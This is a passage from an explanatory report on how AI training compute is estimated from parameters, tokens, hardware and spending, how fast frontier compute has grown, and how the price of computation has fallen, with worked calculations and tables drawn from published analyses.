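The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a language model compares each token with others in the same passage. These comparisons multiply tokens by each other instead of by weights, so the amount of arithmetic depends on the length of the passage. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives a formula in which attention adds s / 6h to the other arithmetic in each layer, where s is the length of the passage in tokens and h is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. GPT-3 had s = 2,048 and h = 12,288, so attention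 added about 3%. With passages of 128,000 tokens and the same h, it would add up to 174%, and 6ND could miss as much as 64% of the total arithmetic.

The rule also fails for networks that use each weight many times per example. AlexNet applies the same small sets of weights across the whole image. It has about 60 million parameters, and counting six operations per parameter per image gives an estimate about 12 times too low.

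Chips sometimes do more arithmetic than the rule allows for. To save memory, engineers often discard the results of the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. This adds a second forward pass and brings the total to about eight operations per parameter per token. The Megatron-LM paper includes the repeated pass in its operation count, and Epoch AI cites utilisation of 43% to 52% for that team's runs. Excluding the repeated pass, which does not improve the model, utilisation is about 32% to 39%. A forecaster who takes a utilisation rate from one paper and an operation count from another can therefore be wrong by a third.

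### Models that use part of their parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Some of their layers contain many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router network selects a few of them for each token. The other experts add no computation for that token, so N in the formula should be the number of active parameters, not the total.

*UberWeb* (2026) works this out for Trinity Large, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. Its developers trained it on 17 trillion tokens:

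6 × 13 × 10^9 × 17 × 10^12 ≈ 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the total would give 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 31 times too high. It would also put the estimate above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

### Converting compute to pod time

A full TPU v3 pod peaks at 126 petaFLOP/s. At 50% utilisation it does 6.3 × 10^16 operations per second, or 5.4 × 10^21 a day, so training GPT-3 on it would take about 58 days. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take the same pod about 250 years. Even a TPU 8t pod from 2026 would need about a year at the same utilisation, using 16-bit arithmetic.

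A 58-day training run is realistic, because Google has done a very similar one. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) reports training a 137-billion-parameter dialogue model on 1,024 TPU v3 chips, the number in a full pod, for 57.7 days at 56.5% utilisation. That comes to 3.55 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 used.

Counting gives a higher figure for the same model. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists 674 billion training tokens and 5.54 × 10^23 FLOP for LaMDA, 1.56 times the hardware figure. To do that much work in 57.7 days, the chips would have had to run at 88% of peak, far above the 57.8% that Google later reached with PaLM. One of the published inputs must be wrong or describe something other than this run. The hardware figure is easier to believe here because it uses the utilisation Google reported rather than an assumed one.

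D is the number of tokens that the model processed in training, which can be smaller than the dataset, as it was for LaMDA, or larger, if the developers go through the data several times. LaMDA's dataset holds 2.81 trillion tokens, and using that number for D would give 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 6.5 times the hardware figure.

### What the estimate leaves out

Both methods estimate the compute used in the run that produced the finished model, and often only in its pre-training. They leave out failed runs, experiments, synthetic data generation and, in many cases, reinforcement learning (training by reward) after pre-training.

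**Experiments and failed runs.** In 2024 the usual view was that experiments and failed runs roughly doubled the compute needed to develop a model. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that development took 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2, based on the few projects that had published details. The smaller versions of GPT-3 used 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which adds 14% to the main run before counting any failures. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, smaller models took about 63% of the compute. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.

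Newer estimates are much higher. Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about 10 times as much on research and development compute as on final runs, Z.ai about 8 times and MiniMax about 4 times. The estimates differ partly because Cottier and colleagues looked at the development of one model, while Denain and Wu counted all of a company's research spending for a year, including work on later models and ideas that failed.

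The newer figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on press reports of $3 billion for training compute in 2024 and $1 billion for research compute, amortized over "multiple years". The analysts guessed two years, which brings research to $2 billion and the total to $5 billion. They estimated that about $500 million of this went to final runs. The share MiniMax spent on final runs depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

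These are shares of spending, which can differ from shares of operations. If experiments run at half the utilisation of final runs, a final run that accounts for 10% of spending performs 18% of the operations.

The compute used in a final training run can even fall while a company's spending on research compute rises. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI very likely used fewer operations to train GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5. Over the same period, OpenAI's yearly spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

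In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2N operations to generate each answer token and 6N to train on it, for a total of 8N. Some methods also run a reference copy of the model over the answers, which adds 2N per token and brings the total to 10N.

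Suppose a hypothetical model with 100 billion active parameters generates 16 answers of 10,000 tokens to each of a million prompts during reinforcement learning. That is 160 billion tokens, and at 10N FLOP per token, this stage uses 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Pre-training the same model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so reinforcement learning adds less than 2%. With ten times as many prompts, it would add about 18%.

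Real figures for post-training compute are scarce. According to Epoch AI, most language models until recently used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, but reasoning models changed that from about September 2024. For the reasoning training of OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI's analysts used a range of 1% to 30% of the underlying model's training compute. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1% of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported xAI's statement that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok 3, but the amount can't be calculated without a figure for Grok 3.

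Reinforcement learning also takes more chip time per operation than pre-training. A model generates its answers one token at a time and must read its weights from memory at every step, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, against 15% to 35% for pre-training. Using the geometric mean of each range, a company that gave both stages equal chip time would do between a seventh and just under half as many operations in reinforcement learning as in pre-training.

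**Synthetic data.** A large model can write training text for a smaller one, which takes two operations per active parameter of the large model for each token. Suppose a model with 400 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens, and a model with 30 billion trains on those and 10 trillion others. Writing the text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP and training takes only 2.7 × 10^24, so a standard estimate, which counts only the training, would miss more than half of the compute. It is also unclear whether the smaller model's total should include a share of the compute used to train the larger one. The spending estimates for OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai don't separate synthetic data from experiments, so they can't be used to work out how much was spent on synthetic data.

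### Models whose makers disclose nothing

Leading companies now rarely publish the sizes of their models or training datasets. Analysts work around this, as Epoch AI did when it listed 33 models that probably used at least 10^25 FLOP.

Researchers sometimes estimate compute from the cost of training. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $30 million, that budget would buy 15 million H100 hours at $2 an hour, which at 40% utilisation gives 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is 3.4 × 10^25, with a range from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26.

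Sometimes analysts have only a comparison with another model. Inflection wrote that its model Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on second-hand reports of its hardware and training time, which would put Inflection-2.5 at 8.4 × 10^24. But Inflection-2.5's weaker predecessor had used 1.0 × 10^25, so the analysts entered that figure instead, which is a sensible judgement but not a measurement.

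Epoch AI also based its estimate for Grok 4 on an earlier model, Grok 3. It made assumptions about the increase and arrived at 246 million H100-hours, warning that xAI's statements are often vague. At peak 16-bit speed, those hours would yield 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The headline figure of 5 × 10^26 FLOP implies 57% utilisation, which is above Epoch AI's typical range of 30% to 50%. That range would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Some use of 8-bit arithmetic could explain the gap, but heavy use of reinforcement learning would widen it.

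When there is no usable information about money or hardware, analysts estimate a model's compute from its scores on benchmarks (standard tests). For each benchmark, they fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then read off the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score. They take the median over all the benchmarks. Epoch AI checked the method by hiding the compute of models for which it was known and estimating it from their scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The largest listed error was for DeepSeek-V2, where the estimate was 4.6 times the true compute, probably because the model's designers got unusually good results from each operation.

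The error is probably larger for secret models, since the check used models whose makers publish their methods. The approach also fails for reasoning models, which score higher by computing for longer when they answer. Using these estimates to test whether compute predicts performance would be circular, because they were derived from performance.

Two methods can give very different estimates, as they do for GPT-4.5. The estimate from its test scores was 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI separately estimated that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Mid-range values, about 63,000 chips for 122 days, give 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation, four times as much. Even the lowest values in both ranges give 9 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation. The estimates would be closer if the chips spent part of that time on other work.

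Epoch AI labels each entry in its database by how uncertain its estimates are. The 90% range extends a factor of 3 either way for "Confident" entries, 10 for "Likely" and 31 for "Speculative". GPT-4 is labeled "Speculative", which would put its training compute anywhere from about twice that of GPT-3 to more than that of Grok 4. But the label reflects whichever of a model's compute, parameters and data is least certain, so GPT-4's compute is probably known more precisely than this range suggests.

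If compute grows 5× a year, an error of a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, and an error of a factor of 31 equals just over two years. An estimate for a single model whose training compute is undisclosed is therefore poor evidence that growth has sped up or slowed down.

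## Measuring how fast training compute has grown

Analysts calculate a growth rate from many models' compute estimates, so errors in the individual estimates partly cancel. They choose a set of models, plot the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date, and fit a straight line. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the points fall along a line whose slope gives the growth rate. Published rates for the years since 2010 range from about 2× to about 12× a year, mostly because analysts chose different models and dates.

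### Fitting the line

Five well-known models are enough to show the arithmetic:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 5.0 × 10^17 | 17.70 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.5 × 10^23 | 23.18 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 23.50 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25.32 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 26.70 |

AlphaGo Zero, built by Google's DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself. *AI and compute* found that training compute grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. AlexNet used 0.0058 petaFLOP/s-days, which implies that AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 × 0.0058 = 1,740 petaFLOP/s-days, or 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

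The usual method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If t is the date in years, y is the logarithm of compute, and t̄ and ȳ are their averages, then

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)² = 66.4 / 98.7 ≈ 0.67

Compute therefore grew by 0.67 orders of magnitude a year, or about 4.7×, which is a doubling time of 5.4 months.

With so few points, removing one model can change the estimated growth rate a lot. Without AlexNet, the rate falls to 3.0× a year. Without AlphaGo Zero, it rises only to 5.1×, although AlphaGo Zero is about 20 times above the line and AlexNet only about 5 times below it. AlexNet has more effect because a point at either end of the period tilts the line much more than a point near the middle.

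Analysts usually estimate the uncertainty in the growth rate with a bootstrap. They draw a random sample from their list of models, allowing repeats, refit the line, and do this many times. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, drew 1,000 samples and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. They also multiplied each compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates. For 13 game-playing systems, they got a doubling time of 4.5 months, but the interval was so wide that compute for games could have been shrinking.

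A bootstrap only measures the uncertainty that comes from which models happened to be in the sample. It can't correct for a selection rule that picks the wrong kind of model, or guarantee that the trend will continue.

### The main published fits

OpenAI's 2018 analysis covered 15 well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate it. The fitted doubling time was 3.4 months, which is growth of 11.5× a year. AI Impacts, a research project, quotes the original announcement as giving 3.5 months in the text and 3.43 in the chart's caption.

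OpenAI divided the period by how many chips researchers could use together. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight graphics chips, and from 2014 to 2016, most used 10 to 100. In 2016 and 2017, new methods, such as training on very large batches, let researchers use many more chips in parallel. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI covered older systems back to the perceptron of 1959 and found that training compute doubled about every two years until 2012. OpenAI intended these older estimates to be right only to an order of magnitude, and they barely reflect the booms and busts in AI funding.

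Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 "milestone" systems. Each had to advance the state of the art and meet another criterion, such as being historically important or having more than 1,000 citations, though for models from 2020 onwards the researchers relied on their own judgement. They found that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. They also identified a separate group of very large models, starting with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015, whose training compute was roughly 100 times that of the others and doubled about every ten months.

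Epoch AI updated this work in 2024 with 333 estimates for models released since 2010, more than three times as many as before. It recommended summarizing recent growth as 4× to 5× a year. Its November 2026 dashboard gives a rate of 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

| Source | Models | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
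| *AI and compute* | Older headline results | 1959–2012 | 1.4× | about 2 years |
| *AI and compute* | 15 compute-heavy systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 19 milestone systems | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 21.3 months (17.0–29.3) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 milestone systems, without the very large ones | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 5.7 months (4.3–9.0) |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large systems | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 9.9 months (7.7–17.1) |
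| Epoch AI | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 4.1× (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3× (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 months |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest, without two AlphaGo versions | 2018–2024 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 months |
| Epoch AI | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 months |
| Epoch AI | Five largest language models | 2020–2026 | 5× (4–6) | 5.2 months |

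Epoch AI's intervals here are for 90% and Sevilla and colleagues' are for 95%, so their widths are not directly comparable.

### Why the fits differ

Some analysts want to know how much compute a typical important model uses, and others want the largest run at each date. The measured growth rate also depends on how "largest" is defined. Sevilla and colleagues counted a model as very large if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time, on a logarithmic scale. They picked out the large models by eye, then chose a threshold to match. Epoch AI later switched to the ten largest models at each date. On the same 2024 data, the old definition gives growth of 3.7× a year and the new one 5.3×. Replacing ten with any number from 5 to 20 makes little difference, with results between 5.15× and 5.44×.

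Sevilla and colleagues warn that outliers dominate a trend fitted only to models that set a record for training compute, although this looks like the most direct way to follow the frontier. An outlier can also remove other models from the sample. The researchers counted seven record-setters between 2016 and 2022. Removing AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master raised the count to nine, because models that had used too little compute to beat AlphaGo Zero now set records.

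The two Go programs distort many of the fits. According to Epoch AI, they are unusual because most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. They used far more compute than anything else in 2017, so they make growth look faster before that year and slower after it. Epoch AI finds growth of roughly 5× a year over the whole period, and two other estimates differ from this in the expected directions. OpenAI's sample ended just after AlphaGo Zero and gave 11.5× a year. The very large group in Sevilla and colleagues' data has the Go programs near its beginning and gave only 2.3×.

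Splitting the data into two periods can make growth look faster in each period than it does overall. When Sevilla and colleagues refitted roughly OpenAI's period, September 2012 to December 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. From then until February 2022 it doubled every 4.5 months, but over the whole period it doubled every 5.7 months. This happens because the trend line for the earlier years ends at about 10^21 FLOP, while the line for the later years begins 20 times lower. Leaving out the very large models narrows the gap to a factor of about 5.

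The refit's doubling time of 3.7 months also has an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes Epoch AI's current estimate of 5.2 months. Even with twice as many models as OpenAI had used, the data from those years could not rule out the slower growth that followed.

The choice of start date affects the measured growth rate most when a field is catching up. Language models used little training compute in 2017, and the compute used to train notable ones grew 9.5× a year from then until 2024. Epoch AI found that growth for the ten largest language models slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, when GPT-3 brought them level with the largest AI models of any kind. Extrapolating the 9.5× rate therefore assumes that the catch-up growth will continue.

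Growth at the frontier as a whole also seems to have slowed around 2018, to about 4.2× a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Above roughly 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build. This fits well with OpenAI's account of moving from a few chips to hundreds. But the estimated date and size of the slowdown depend on the method, and including the two AlphaGo programs lowers the recent rate to 3.3× a year.

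### Testing the 2018 line

AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017 and Grok 4 in July 2025, 93 months later. At one doubling every 3.4 months, the line predicts

93 / 3.4 ≈ 27.4 doublings

2^27.4 ≈ 1.7 × 10^8

1.5 × 10^23 × 1.7 × 10^8 ≈ 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the prediction is too high by a factor of about 50,000. Over such a long period, even how the doubling time is rounded matters, and using 3.5 months, the figure in OpenAI's original text, reduces the factor to about 30,000.

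The actual increase was about 3,300-fold, or 2.8× a year. That is well below 5× because AlphaGo Zero was so far above the trend when it came out. Even at 5× a year, a projection that started from AlphaGo Zero would have been about 80 times too high by July 2025. Starting at an outlier therefore accounts for a factor of about 80 in the error, and the assumed growth rate accounts for a factor of about 650. Extending a trend line from its own fitted value is safer than extending it from the highest point on the chart.

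The error was visible by May 2020, when the trend line predicted about 8 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-3 used less than a two-hundredth of that. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 had needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero and argued that growth had stalled. As a forecast, this was also wrong, because he was measuring from the same outlier.

OpenAI wrote that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but that it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop "in the short term". It also thought several more years at that pace were possible.

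The 2022 trend line for very large models, by contrast, was too low. It ended at about 8 × 10^23 FLOP in early 2022 and doubled every 9.9 months, so extending it to July 2025 gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 35 times as much. Some of that gap is expected, since a record-breaking model should lie above a line through the middle of a group. Sevilla and colleagues had also said that the apparent slowdown might be noise.

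Epoch AI tested its estimate of the growth rate by projecting from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Growth of 4× a year gave 1 × 10^25 FLOP and 5× gave 3 × 10^25, on either side of Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4. The test is weakened by the fact that GPT-4 was already in the data that produced the rates. Epoch AI also reports that an analyst working before GPT-3 came out would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for the ten largest. Projecting at those rates gives between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. That range includes Epoch AI's estimate, but its top is more than eight times its bottom after less than three years of growth.

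### The largest known runs

Epoch AI identifies xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4, released five months later, raised the record by less than 10%. Estimates for other models from that period that may have passed 10^26 FLOP are less certain. Epoch AI lists Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP but labels the figure speculative, and its two methods of estimating GPT-4.5's training compute give results that differ by a factor of about four.

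If the largest training run had grown 5× a year since Grok 4, it would be about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in November 2026. Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known run in a summary of its findings that also lists a dataset launched in September 2026. Parts of the summary may be out of date, since its figure for the largest data centre is less than half the one on the November dashboard. Epoch AI had projected that about 30 models would be trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but nobody outside the companies can check whether this has happened unless they disclose their training compute.

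Secrecy explains only part of the gap after Grok 4. In October 2025, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* noted that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models, each roughly 100 times larger than the last. OpenAI very likely trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5. Companies were getting more from reinforcement learning on smaller models and also needed their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Estimates for late 2025 are only guesses. A forum comment in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were probably the first models since GPT-4 to combine a notably larger size with all the newer techniques. It puts their training compute at 10 to 25 times that of GPT-4, about the same scale as Grok 3 and Grok 4.

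Current hardware could support much larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that the largest site could do over 20 such runs a month, or nearly one run the size of Grok 4's. Colossus 2, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 40% utilisation, could do 4 × 10^27 FLOP in about 80 days. A run on the trend line was therefore possible in 2026 if a company gave a whole site to one model for that long.

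### Whether outsiders can still see the trend

The estimates are weakest for the leading companies. Of the 33 models that Epoch AI listed in mid-2025 as probably above 10^25 FLOP, eight have no compute estimate, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nine have a high-precision estimate, but none of those nine models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If the largest training runs are missing from the data because companies don't disclose their compute, the fitted growth rate will be too low. If analysts fill the gaps by assuming a typical increase over the previous model, the trend will seem to continue even if it hasn't.

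A chart of records also hides a slowdown because the highest value so far can never fall. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* tracks this running maximum from Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and warns that recent months may be revised. When no one discloses a larger run, the chart goes flat, and a reader can't tell whether growth has paused or larger runs are going undisclosed.

The dashboard's figure of ~10,000× growth since 2020 describes the trend among the five largest language models at any time. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew only about 1,600-fold, or 4.2× a year. Both figures can be right, because GPT-3 was much larger than the other leading language models of 2020.

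The largest models are also no longer reliably the best ones. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times the compute of GPT-4, which implies growth of under 1.6× a year. Over the same period, the compute used in the largest runs kept growing by about 5× a year. The largest runs may therefore be the wrong series to use for forecasting what the best systems can do. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data also make training compute harder to define.

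Other measurements can partly replace operation counts. Satellite images and permits make data centres hard to hide, and Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3× a year. If training runs are still growing 5× a year, they must be lasting longer, taking up a larger share of each site or spreading over several sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute of five leading developers, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. These totals include experiments and inference, so they only set an upper limit on the size of a final training run.

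OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives a different kind of evidence. It reports the log-perplexity of the company's models, which is their pre-training loss on text held out from training, in this case OpenAI's own code. The figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has now fallen below 0.8. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's chart of these figures as showing little change in pre-training from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a very large improvement up to GPT-6.2. He mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that this pattern comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, but doubts it.

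OpenAI attributes the improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, so its pre-training runs have probably grown. We can't tell by how much from the loss, because methods changed too. If they hadn't, and the exponent of 0.05 from Kaplan and colleagues applied, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute. But that exponent came from a different kind of text. The loss also doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds after pre-training.

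Outside reviewers with access to a company's records can make better estimates. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. Compute could still have been growing several-fold a year, since steady growth would not by itself make progress speed up. But readers can't work out the growth rate from the report. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder for others to check.

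## Measuring the falling price of computation

Published figures for the price of computation mix at least three prices. The hardware price is the cost of a chip per unit of peak speed. The lifetime price is everything an owner spends on a chip over its working life, including electricity and hosting, divided by the number of operations it performs. The rental price is the hourly charge for using somebody else's chip. Most published trends follow the hardware price, which has fallen for decades, but rental prices rose sharply in 2026.

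All three are prices for operations, not results. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance also falls because better methods need fewer operations.

### Operations per dollar for one chip

Epoch AI puts the price of an Nvidia H100 in 2025 at $26,000. The chip's 16-bit peak is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, so the hardware price works out at

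9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s ÷ $26,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar

That is a speed per dollar. To turn it into an amount of computation, an analyst needs to know how long the chip runs, how busy it is and what else the owner pays for:

operations per dollar = (peak speed × utilisation × lifetime in seconds) ÷ (purchase + power + hosting)

Suppose the owner keeps the H100 for four years, or 1.26 × 10^8 seconds, and averages 30% utilisation, including idle time. A share of a server and network adds, say, $12,000, bringing the purchase to $38,000. The chip and its share of the server and cooling might draw 1.3 kilowatts, which costs about $3,600 over four years at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Space, staff and repairs at $2,000 a year add $8,000.

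(9.89 × 10^14 × 0.30 × 1.26 × 10^8) ÷ ($38,000 + $3,600 + $8,000) ≈ 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

The chip's price and speed are published figures, and the other inputs are round assumptions. On these assumptions, the chip makes up just over half of the cost and electricity only 7%, so a trend in chip prices leaves out nearly half of what the owner pays. The result also depends on the chip's assumed lifetime. If the owner ran it for six years instead of four, each dollar would buy about a third more operations, with no improvement in the hardware.

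The owner also has to finance the purchase. At 10% interest, paying off $38,000 over four years costs about $48,000. This raises the total to about $59,600, or $1.70 per hour of the chip's life, and lowers operations per dollar to 6.3 × 10^17.

### The record since 1850

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) calculated lifetime prices for a much longer period. He compared 253 computing devices, from mechanical calculators to the personal computers of 2006, with a person working by hand. His unit of computing power is the speed of a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. For each machine he assumed 10% interest, 10% depreciation a year and 2,000 hours of use a year, and added an estimate of operating costs.

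After inflation, the price of a unit of computation fell about seven-trillion-fold between 1850 and 2006, with nearly all of the fall coming after the mid-1940s. Nordhaus found that the price fell at a logarithmic rate of 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 64% a year after that. A logarithmic rate of 64% means that the price drops by 47% in a year (e^−0.64 ≈ 0.53) and a dollar buys 90% more (e^0.64 ≈ 1.90). In the earlier period, a dollar bought about 45% more each year.

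AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared several such histories and found that the number of instructions per second a dollar could buy had grown tenfold roughly every five years since the 1940s. For floating-point operations, a tenfold gain took about 7.7 years. Progress was slower in the 2010s. At the rate seen in data from about 2011 to 2017, the cheapest hardware would take 10 to 16 years to deliver a tenfold gain per dollar. Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) also dates a slowdown to the mid-2010s, but it included new types of chip and cloud services and found that costs were still falling rapidly.

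### Prices of graphics chips

Most AI training runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of chip that Nvidia sells, so later studies looked at GPUs alone. The results depend heavily on the number format. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) estimated that the price of computation would take 17 years to fall tenfold in 32-bit arithmetic, 10 years in 16-bit arithmetic, and 5 years for 16-bit multiply-adds, the operation that neural networks mostly use. At those rates, a dollar buys 15%, 26% and 58% more computation each year, respectively.

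*Trends in GPU price performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, Epoch AI, 2022) used a larger set of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Across that set, 32-bit speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72). For 26 GPUs that machine-learning researchers had used, it doubled every 2.07 years (1.54 to 3.13). The second interval includes 2.46, so the difference could easily be chance. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspected that the faster doubling came from researchers moving to better chips over time. They recommended 2.5 years as the underlying doubling time.

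Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, restricted the question to one company's chips for data centres, 102 models from 2007 to 2025. They fitted a separate trend to each feature:

| Feature | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.43 years |
| 32-bit speed | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size and bandwidth | about 23% | 3.3 to 3.4 years |
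| Release price | 15% | 5.03 years |

Chip prices rise much more slowly than chip speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues divided the speed trend by the price trend and found that 16-bit speed per dollar grew 41% a year, without adjusting for inflation.

Memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 8% a year, doubling about every nine years. Programs that spend most of their time waiting for data, such as those generating text one token at a time, have therefore become cheaper far more slowly than the 41% implies.

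The 41% also includes gains that cannot happen again. Nvidia's older chips had no circuits for 16-bit arithmetic, so the study uses their 32-bit speeds. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and special matrix units in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. A tenfold gain spread over 18 years is 13.6% a year. Removing it would, very roughly, cut the growth in speed per dollar from 41% to 24% a year. Chip designers may find other one-off improvements, but a forecaster who extends the 41% assumes they will keep doing so.

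The price data are weak as well. Large customers negotiate bulk deals, and Nvidia usually gives no official price for its best chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to drop about a third of the GPUs from their per-dollar calculations because they couldn't find a reliable price.

### Weighting chips by what buyers spend

Both GPU studies give a rarely sold chip the same weight as a best-seller. In August 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate that weights chips by spending instead. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, it takes

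performance per dollar = Σ (peak speed × bit width × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The sums cover 24 types of chip from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Multiplying speed by bit width puts different number formats on one scale. The result is the average value buyers got for their money, rather than the best value on offer.

A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in early 2023 and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% interval: 36% to 66%), which corresponds to a doubling time of 1.7 years.

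| Source | Hardware | Years | Extra computation per dollar each year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
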